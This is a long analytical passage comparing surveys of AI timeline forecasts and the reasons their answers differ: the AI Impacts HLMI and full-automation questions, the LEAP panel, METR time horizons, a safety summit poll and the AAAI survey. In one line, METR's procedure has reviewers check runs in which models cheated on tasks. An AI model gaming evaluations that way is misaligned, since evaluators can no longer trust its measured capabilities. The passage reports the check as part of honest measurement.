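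The other difference is in the questions that came first. The HLMI group went straight to the question about all tasks. The FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and gave dates for that too, before answering the question about all occupations.

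In the 2016 answers, the dates became progressively later. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, the median wait for a 50% chance was as follows.

| What machines could do | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 years |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 years |
| Surgeon's job | 30 years |
| AI researcher's job | 50 years |
| An occupation among the last to be automatable | 100 years |
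| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 years |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 years |

Before respondents were asked about FAOL, they had already given a date for the hardest job they could think of, and full automation could not logically come before that. They were still not entirely consistent, since the median for FAOL is ten years earlier than the median for that last job. The HLMI group did not have to think of any hard cases, and its median date for machines that could do everything was ten years earlier than the other group's date for machines that could do AI research.

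In 2023, the respondents who named a last occupation to be automated most often chose one in computing or mathematics, the category that includes their own work. Scientific occupations came next, followed by health care.

I find the order of the questions a more convincing explanation than the missing instruction, but the surveys can't confirm it because nobody received the FAOL question without the list of jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest it may be a *framing effect*, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. They add that respondents may see a weaker connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. Someone who reads "full automation of labor" might, for instance, imagine a world where nobody works, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

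The FAOL date may be more reliable because those respondents had to consider actual jobs, but thinking about the hardest job may also have made them too pessimistic. A third method, which extrapolates from the progress respondents had seen in their own research areas, gave a date much closer to the HLMI date. Many researchers probably had no settled date in mind, so their answers depended partly on how the question was asked.

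### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

The fixed-years form had a smaller effect than the list of jobs, but the effect appeared in every survey. In 2016, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of 30 percent. If the form of the question made no difference, the second answer should also have been 50 percent.

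Zhang and colleagues found the same in 2019, when forecast waits were 57 percent shorter under the fixed-probabilities form. In 2023 the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years for respondents who gave years and after 34 for those who gave probabilities. The published figure of 24 years blends the two and depends on the pollsters' decision to give each form to half of the respondents.

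The next table gives the median answers to all four versions, before any curve fitting. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| HLMI: chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| HLMI: chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
| FAOL: years until a 50% chance | 90 | 70 |
| FAOL: chance within 20 years | 0.01% | 2% |
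| FAOL: chance within 50 years | 3% | 10% |

The fixed-years questions use 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL because of a typing error in 2016. AI Impacts kept the error so that the surveys would remain comparable.

The forecasts in every row moved earlier between 2016 and 2023. This shift is more dependable than any single date because it doesn't depend on choosing between the versions or on how they are combined. The versions still differ greatly. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2043 in the first row but a 10 percent chance by 2073 in the last, so what a journalist with access to only one of these rows reported would have depended on which one it was.

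Grace and colleagues used both forms in 2016 because they found no clear guidance on which produces more accurate forecasts. Earlier polls of AI researchers had mostly asked for years, while psychologists who study forecasting tend to ask for probabilities. A fair comparison of these surveys with Müller and Bostrom's therefore uses only the answers from people who gave years. In 2016 the median of those answers was about 2057, roughly 17 years later than the 2040 Müller and Bostrom had found three years earlier. AI Impacts was surprised by the later date, given the progress between the two surveys, but noted that its definition of HLMI was stricter.

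### One date in place of two, and a survey still unpublished

In a reanalysis, Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. Doing this, and using the median instead of the mean, gives a 20 percent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

The argument for a single figure is that readers otherwise choose the date they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later FAOL date. This is a good reason to report both dates together, but a weaker reason to merge them. If the list of jobs pushed the FAOL answers too late, or its absence left the HLMI answers too early, then the merged date of 2073 combines two answers, at least one of which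 is distorted. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging them is an improvement.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 its FAQ listed the results as "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. The 2023 survey therefore remains the latest in the series with published results.

Researchers answered the survey that October, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Nine months later, an AI system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years in the 14 months before the survey, so the same researchers probably wouldn't still give 2047 today.

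## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 and 2026

Most of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 had not answered an earlier one, so the results show little about how many individuals had changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is designed to track such changes by surveying the same people repeatedly. The project will run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

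Sarma and colleagues want a survey like this because yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and because the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes for anyone to tell which forecasters are reliable. Some of LEAP's questions are about the next few months or years, and some of the answers are already known.

### Who the experts are

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025.

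| Experts in Wave 2 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff at policy think tanks | 97 | 35% |
| Computer scientists | 63 | 23% |
| Economists | 60 | 22% |
| People working in industry | 57 | 21% |

AI Impacts polled only people who had published AI research, whereas more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or work at think tanks. Those experts may know more than machine learning researchers about costs and regulation, but less about what the next model will be able to do. The mix of people could partly explain any difference between the dates forecast in the two surveys.

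The institute describes LEAP as monthly, though the first eight waves took about eleven months. Each wave has its own theme. Wave 2 was about science and medicine, while Wave 4, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included questions about whether AI that helps to develop AI could set off an explosion of capabilities. Because LEAP covers so many topics, the institute rarely repeats a question. Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat one from Wave 1.

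### The same people, nine months later

The repeated question was how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. Each panelist answered by dividing 100 percent among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute could match both sets of answers for 264 experts and superforecasters.

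| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These figures compare answers from the same people, so the change can't be explained by the second sample happening to include more enthusiasts. The same is true of the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues traced from 2016 to 2019.

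Matched answers also show that about a quarter of the participants changed their forecasts by more than one level in nine months, with 15 percent raising them and 11 percent lowering them. Because these changes nearly canceled out, two one-off surveys would have shown a small rise in the average and given the impression that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The superforecasters moved further than the experts. Between 2025 and 2026, their most common choice for the likeliest level rose from 7, the technology of the decade, to 8. Among the matched experts, the share who thought level 8 likeliest grew from 38 to 53 percent.

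None of this gives a date for human-level machines, since a technology could matter as much as electricity and still be unable to do most jobs. A weakness of panels is that people who agree to answer questions about AI for three years probably follow AI news more closely than their colleagues do, and answering the questions may make them follow it even more closely.

### A date that depends on a vote

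In Wave 8, the experts also gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These forecasts are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Superforecasters also thought this 80 percent likely, and their median year for AGI was 2047.

The 2023 AI Impacts forecast for HLMI gives the same year, but this is a coincidence, because HLMI includes physical work and its forecast has no such condition.

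To remove the condition from the experts' dates, multiply each probability by 0.80:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

If the probability rises in a straight line from 40 percent in 2050 to 60 percent in 2065, it reaches 50 percent in 2057 or 2058. A headline that says experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore leaves out an assumption that makes the date seven or eight years earlier.

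The corrected date is only illustrative, as three invented panelists show:

| Panelist | Chance the panel ever agrees | Chance of agreement by 2050, if it ever agrees | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the last column, which multiplies each panelist's own two answers, has a median of 30 percent. Only the institute has the individual answers needed to do this calculation correctly.

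Tying the question to a vote gives it a clear outcome, which most AGI forecasts lack. But it also means the missing 20 percent covers both the case where nobody has built AGI by 2100 and the case where somebody has but most panelists won't call it that. The second is a real possibility, given that Jensen Huang and Shane Legg disagreed in September 2026 about whether AGI had arrived, though they were looking at the same AI models. The definition also leaves some room for argument. In the main text of its Wave 8 summary, the institute sets the bar at the 90th percentile of human professionals, but in a footnote it describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder.

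The Forecasting Research Institute had already misreported answers to an earlier question about the panel's future opinion. In an early wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match when the time came. It then reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to see a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 20 percent for a scenario they thought had no chance. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, though it is still the probability of a majority opinion.

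The institute had not asked the panel the AGI question before, so it is unknown whether the forecast of 2050 is earlier or later than the one the same people would have given in 2025. Wave 9, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

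Two of the Wave 8 questions have much nearer dates. They concern the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

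1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. It runs the AI model six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
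4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

The curve depends on two numbers. One is the 50 percent horizon, h. The other, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

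80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when β is 1, and the gap is wider when β is smaller. METR's estimates for three models released in 2026 show how much the gap varies.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |
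| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon. It could sometimes do long tasks but was less dependable than Gemini on fairly short ones. One horizon therefore cannot be converted into the other at a fixed rate.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure can't settle whether the panel was right, because it is for 50 percent success on a new and harder set of tasks, while the panel forecast 80 percent horizons on the older benchmark.

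### Three and a half hours by December, eight by 2030

When Wave 8 opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was an hour and a half. The three groups gave these median forecasts.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year a model reaches 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

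On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had already happened by then.

As of August 2026, this was still the highest 80 percent figure that METR listed. The models had improved since then, but METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure them. According to METR's (2026) summary of its Claude Mythos 5 tests, it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR concluded that these tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's (2026) summary of its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 calls that model a substantial step above the earlier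 Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

The best models can very probably now do tasks longer than three and a half hours with 80 percent success, which would mean the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low. But if METR publishes no higher 80 percent figure for the year, the forecast will be recorded as slightly too high.

The 2030 forecast looks much worse, and it fits badly with the experts' own forecast for 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the long-run pace METR reported in 2025. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 means doubling about every 34 months. Judging by their median forecasts, the experts seem to have expected the trend to continue until the end of 2026 and then slow to about a fifth of its speed. The superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, to one doubling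 every 15 months.

A horizon of 8 hours is only about 1.4 doublings beyond what METR measured in May. At the old doubling time of seven months, a model released early in 2027 would reach it. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, and at that pace a model would have reached 8 hours around September 2026. Their figure is for 50 percent horizons, but METR has found the two trends very similar. Some panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. Others may have doubted that METR would manage to measure such long tasks, or may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

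People close to the measurements had the same problem. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, after joining METR, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 50 percent horizon that METR reported in November, 27 hours, is close to her original forecast. She may have abandoned it too soon, though the change of tasks makes even this comparison uncertain.

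All of these figures are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to give a precise estimate. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 42 minutes on the larger set that replaced it.

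In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Taking people's failed attempts into account made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so the trend deserves more trust than any single horizon. But the error may not be uniform, because METR may have used more skilled people on its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

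An expert can forecast 8-hour tasks in 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction, because a model could pass 8 hours on METR's tasks and still be far from AGI. The LEAP definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The human times are based on people new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would be faster. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

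### A Millennium Prize Problem, 14 years early

In 2025 the panel also estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the time of Wave 2.

The median expert gave 60 percent, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the full report on the first waves. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Such splits were common. In the early waves, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

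On September 8, 2026, nearly a year after Wave 2 closed, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute doesn't affect the forecast, because its wording covers substantial help as well as a solution, and the agents gave at least substantial help.

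The 81 percent group was closer than the 30 percent group, but hardly anyone in either can have expected the proof so soon. Suppose each panelist thought the chance was the same in every year until 2040, as long as no proof had appeared. A person who gives a probability P over 15 years then gives the first year

1 − (1 − P)^(1/15)

which is about 10 percent for someone who said 81 percent, 6 percent for the median expert and 2 percent for someone who said 30. If you had trusted the first and last of these people equally in 2025, the proof is a reason to trust the first more than four times as much now, at least about mathematics.

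A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be answered "yes" as soon as it happens, but "no" only after 2040 ends. The earliest results will therefore always come from the areas where AI has moved fastest, which so far are mathematics and software. These results don't show that the panel is too pessimistic about everything. If it has been too optimistic about robots or medicine, it will take years to find out.

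## The earliest and latest answers: AI safety leaders and AAAI researchers

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP expert panel estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050. About two months earlier, 59 leaders in AI safety had given a median of 2033, although their definition of AGI included physical work and the panel's did not. By contrast, most AI researchers in a 2025 survey doubted that current methods would lead to AGI at all. That survey didn't ask for a date, so the researchers and the safety leaders may disagree less than they seem to.

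### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. In February 2026, the organizers surveyed attendees before the meeting and published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. They defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can completely take over more than 90% of the roles people held in 2025. A role counted once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any employer used them.

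| Question | Answers | Median | Middle half | Earliest and latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI | 48 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 59 | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

Even the latest 50 percent year, 2045, is two years earlier than the combined HLMI date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The summit's wording is closer to AI Impacts' question on full automation of labor, for which the 2023 date was 2116. The summit's question left out the hardest tenth of jobs, which must explain some of the 83-year gap between that date and the summit's. The summit's respondents had also seen 28 more months of progress, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in who answered.

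People who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so a survey of people who did will lean toward early dates, whether or not those dates are right. One critic also objected that the organizers had picked guests partly for their agreement with one cluster of organizations, and had promoted essays arguing for some of the priorities that the survey then measured. The organizers accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought the essays had little influence. The essays were about which risks deserve more money and attention, not about dates, so the selection of guests matters more here. Still, some of these people may have entered the field because they had looked closely at the evidence and concluded that AGI was near, so their early dates are not simply a bias.

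The medians also suggest that respondents expect the odds to improve over time. Going from zero in 2026 to 25 percent in 2030 requires a chance of about 7 percent a year, so long as AGI has not come already. Going from 25 percent in 2030 to 50 percent in 2033 requires

1 − (0.50/0.75)^(1/3) ≈ 13 percent

a year. Someone who expected AI to speed up its own development would give answers like these.

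The middle half of the 50 percent years spans only five years, though each respondent may be much less sure than that. One person's forecast can be very wide. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which is known for the early-arrival scenario AI 2027, gave 2027 and 2195 as his 10 and 90 percent years for superintelligence.

The median respondent also put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates.

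### Forecasts from the people who build the models

Leaders of AI companies have given even earlier dates. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* covers a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could be two years away. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis shortened his estimate for artificial general intelligence during the year from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his October interview with the Wall Street Journal.

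| When | Who | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI could be two years away | 2028 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI in two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

If Hassabis had kept his June estimate, by October he would have put AGI between two years and eight months and four years and eight months away. His actual October range started 8 months earlier and ended 20 months earlier than that.

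These leaders see new models before the public does, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also sell the models and need investors to pay for the next ones, so predicting an early date is good for business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports Amodei's own warning that the power and money of AI companies will tempt leaders to play down the risks. The same temptation could affect their forecasts.

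But Hassabis had that incentive in June too, so it doesn't easily explain why his estimate had changed by October. One of his reasons, according to 澎湃新闻, was work at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. This work may be a reason to expect new drugs sooner, but it is weak evidence about AGI, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

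### What 76 percent of the AAAI respondents doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society whose members include many people who worked on AI long before language models. In March 2025 it published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent were mainly academics, 19 percent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

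The best-known result is about scaling, which means building larger models with more data and computing power. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That may not be 76 percent of all 475 respondents, because people could choose which topics to answer questions about. For instance, slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body.

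The question was about a method, and the answers imply no date. The chance of AGI by 2033 depends on two possibilities:

P(AGI by 2033) = P(scaling is enough) × P(by 2033 if it is) + P(it isn't) × P(by 2033 if it isn't)

Two researchers could both think that scaling has a 10 percent chance of being enough, and that AGI would be 90 percent likely by 2033 if it were. If scaling fails, one might still give AGI a 50 percent chance by 2033 because they expect the missing ideas to come quickly, while the other might give it 5 percent.

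- Researcher who expects new ideas soon: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54 percent
- Researcher who doesn't: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 14 percent

Both would have told the AAAI that scaling was unlikely to work, but one of them would have fitted in well at the summit.

TechDefused's *Demis Hassabis why AGI is closer than it looks* reports that Hassabis thinks scaling alone is unlikely to be enough and that one or two breakthroughs are still needed, particularly in continual learning, lasting memory and long-term reasoning. He would therefore side with the 76 percent on the AAAI's question, yet he expects AGI before 2030.

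Many respondents thought human-level reasoning would require *symbolic* methods, which follow explicit rules and logic. When the AAAI asked what minimum share of a system's methods would need to be symbolic, 61.8 percent said at least half. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. People who have spent their careers on symbolic methods have a professional interest in this conclusion. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, works at IBM, which has a research project on combining neural and symbolic methods.

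In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel itself wrote that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to robots as capable as people. It did not argue that human-level machines were far off or impossible.

### The case for early arrival

People who expect AGI soon can point to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, and this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long and would take 6.2 more doublings. Models would therefore manage year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028 at the recent pace, or in mid-2030 at the older pace of a doubling every seven months. People can make this argument without knowing how the remaining problems will be solved, because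 earlier models also had serious unsolved problems and the tasks they could complete kept getting longer.

The trend could also speed up, because models are already good at much of the work in AI research, such as writing code and running experiments that produce a score. Better models can therefore speed up the research that produces their successors. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the big AI companies.

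Suppose 20 years of research remain at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace once, the work takes 10 years. If the pace doubles every year, the first four years cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years of work, and the remaining five years of work take about four months. Two people can therefore agree on how much work is left and still give dates many years apart.

Companies can use more computing power to train larger models and to run more copies of the ones they have. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem did as much work as one agent running continuously for about 100 years. In April 2026 Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. If he was right, companies can buy much of the progress they need, which would be harder if they needed a new idea.

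### The case for late arrival

Skeptics think models have improved most at tasks that are easy to train and test, and that most work doesn't consist of such tasks. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems that scaling won't solve: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalizing to new situations, and reliability.

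Learning from little data may be the most important of these for employment. A new employee can pick up a company's way of working in a few weeks, from a handful of examples that nobody has written down. A model does best when it can train on enormous amounts of text or make huge numbers of attempts that a program can score. Both are possible in mathematics and programming, but not in a hospital ward or a small family firm. On this view, a model's success at proofs and software is weak evidence of how soon it could work in such places.

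Reliability matters because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long job. If a machine gets each step right with probability p and cannot detect its own mistakes, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37 percent of the time. An employer then has to pay someone to check the work, and saves nothing by using the machine if checking takes as long as doing the job.

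AAAI reported in 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about soon stopping AI systems from outputting falsehoods. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky quotes Rossi's complaint that models that could solve Olympiad problems still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. Bouchard goes further and says that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. That claim is too strong, because METR's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons have both grown, so models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length, at least in software.

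Physical work could delay AGI even if everything else went well. Several summit respondents said they gave later dates because physical jobs were included. One expected robots to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. The AAAI panel explained that robots are harder to train because a system that only reads text or watches video does not learn what happens when it acts, and text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers have. Robots can practice in simulations, but the panel asked whether these can be realistic enough for what robots learn there to work in the real world.

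The last argument is that society will adopt AI slowly, as factories did electricity. The summit's dates are for feasibility, not adoption, so this argument doesn't directly contradict them. One respondent made the same point about many arguments for later dates. But slow adoption could delay the technology itself. Companies pay for computing power partly with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. If businesses take ten years to reorganize around AI, that money may arrive too slowly to sustain the present rate of growth. Developers may also need to try a machine in a job and watch it fail before they learn what the job requires.

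### Where the two sides really disagree

Definitions explain some of the disagreement. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a Nature commentary in which four UC San Diego scholars argue that AGI is already here. Hassabis sets a much higher standard. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had. The Navier–Stokes proof would not meet that standard, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before.

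But definitions can't explain why the summit's respondents expected AGI 17 years before the LEAP experts did, since only the summit's definition included physical jobs.

A more important disagreement is whether AGI needs new ideas. The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret because people don't agree on what counts as new. When the AAAI published its report, researchers were already training models to reason step by step, and the panel described this as an active area of research. People who doubted scaling in 2025 can credit later progress to such methods, while enthusiasts can say that companies scaled up what they already had.

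The Navier–Stokes proof has the same ambiguity. Language models found it, and a computer checked it using formal logic. This resembles the combination Rossi recommends, in which a neural network proposes an answer and a symbolic program tests it. But it also shows that a lack of symbolic methods need not delay AGI by much, because engineers can connect a model to an existing proof checker.

Continual learning would be a clearer test. The engineering society IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists it among the abilities that people most often say scaling alone does not address, along with lasting memory and causal reasoning. If ordinary models begin to learn a job over several months without forgetting what they already knew, skeptics would lose one of their best arguments.

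The disagreement about automated research affects predicted dates the most. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. People who expect human-level AI to arrive early would predict this speedup, but more staff or chips could also cause it, and one doubling doesn't show that another will follow.

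There is also a limit to how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of it. If AI takes over a share c of the work and does it instantly, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − c)

times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, and a tenfold increase requires automating 90 percent. IEEE cites an assessment that AI systems still depend on people to formulate the problem, choose the model's design and prepare the training data. If those tasks take up a third of researchers' time, AI can make research at most three times as fast until it learns to do them too.

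Even people who study whether AI can conduct open-ended AI research disagree about how close it is to doing so. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a poll in which 12 of its coauthors estimated the chance that one of the best agents as of June 2026, given an open-ended research question, would write a paper that the question's original researchers would review favorably. Seven put the chance at 30 percent or less, four put it between 40 and 60 percent, and one put it at 95 percent.

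## How to read the spread of answers

Researchers who wrote a study together can disagree widely about what AI can already do. Answers about timelines vary even more, partly because respondents disagree about AI and partly because they differ in how sure they are, how they understand the question and how carefully they answer it.

### Four sources of spread

The gap between a person's early and late estimates shows how unsure they are. For example, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, but gave a one in four chance that it would be below 9 percent.

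Comparing different people's answers to the same question shows how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Adamczewski found that among respondents who gave a year by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, the middle 70 percent put it between 2030 and 2073. Respondents may not have realized how far apart they were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this date. Only 10 percent said "a lot", although at least 30 percent of the dates fell at or beyond the ends of that range.

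Different readings of a question are easiest to spot when a pollster gives randomly chosen groups different wordings. The largest example is the gap between HLMI and full automation of labor, but wording also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. The 2023 survey asked some respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job, and 2043 was a late answer, at the 85th percentile. When it asked other respondents for the probability by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent, which is the same forecast.

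Respondents can also interpret the same question differently, which looks the same as disagreement in the data. AI Impacts notes that when a poll asks when something will happen, nobody knows whether people give the year by which they think it is 50 percent likely or something else. A pollster can check only by asking people to explain their answers, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. Its experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three waves.

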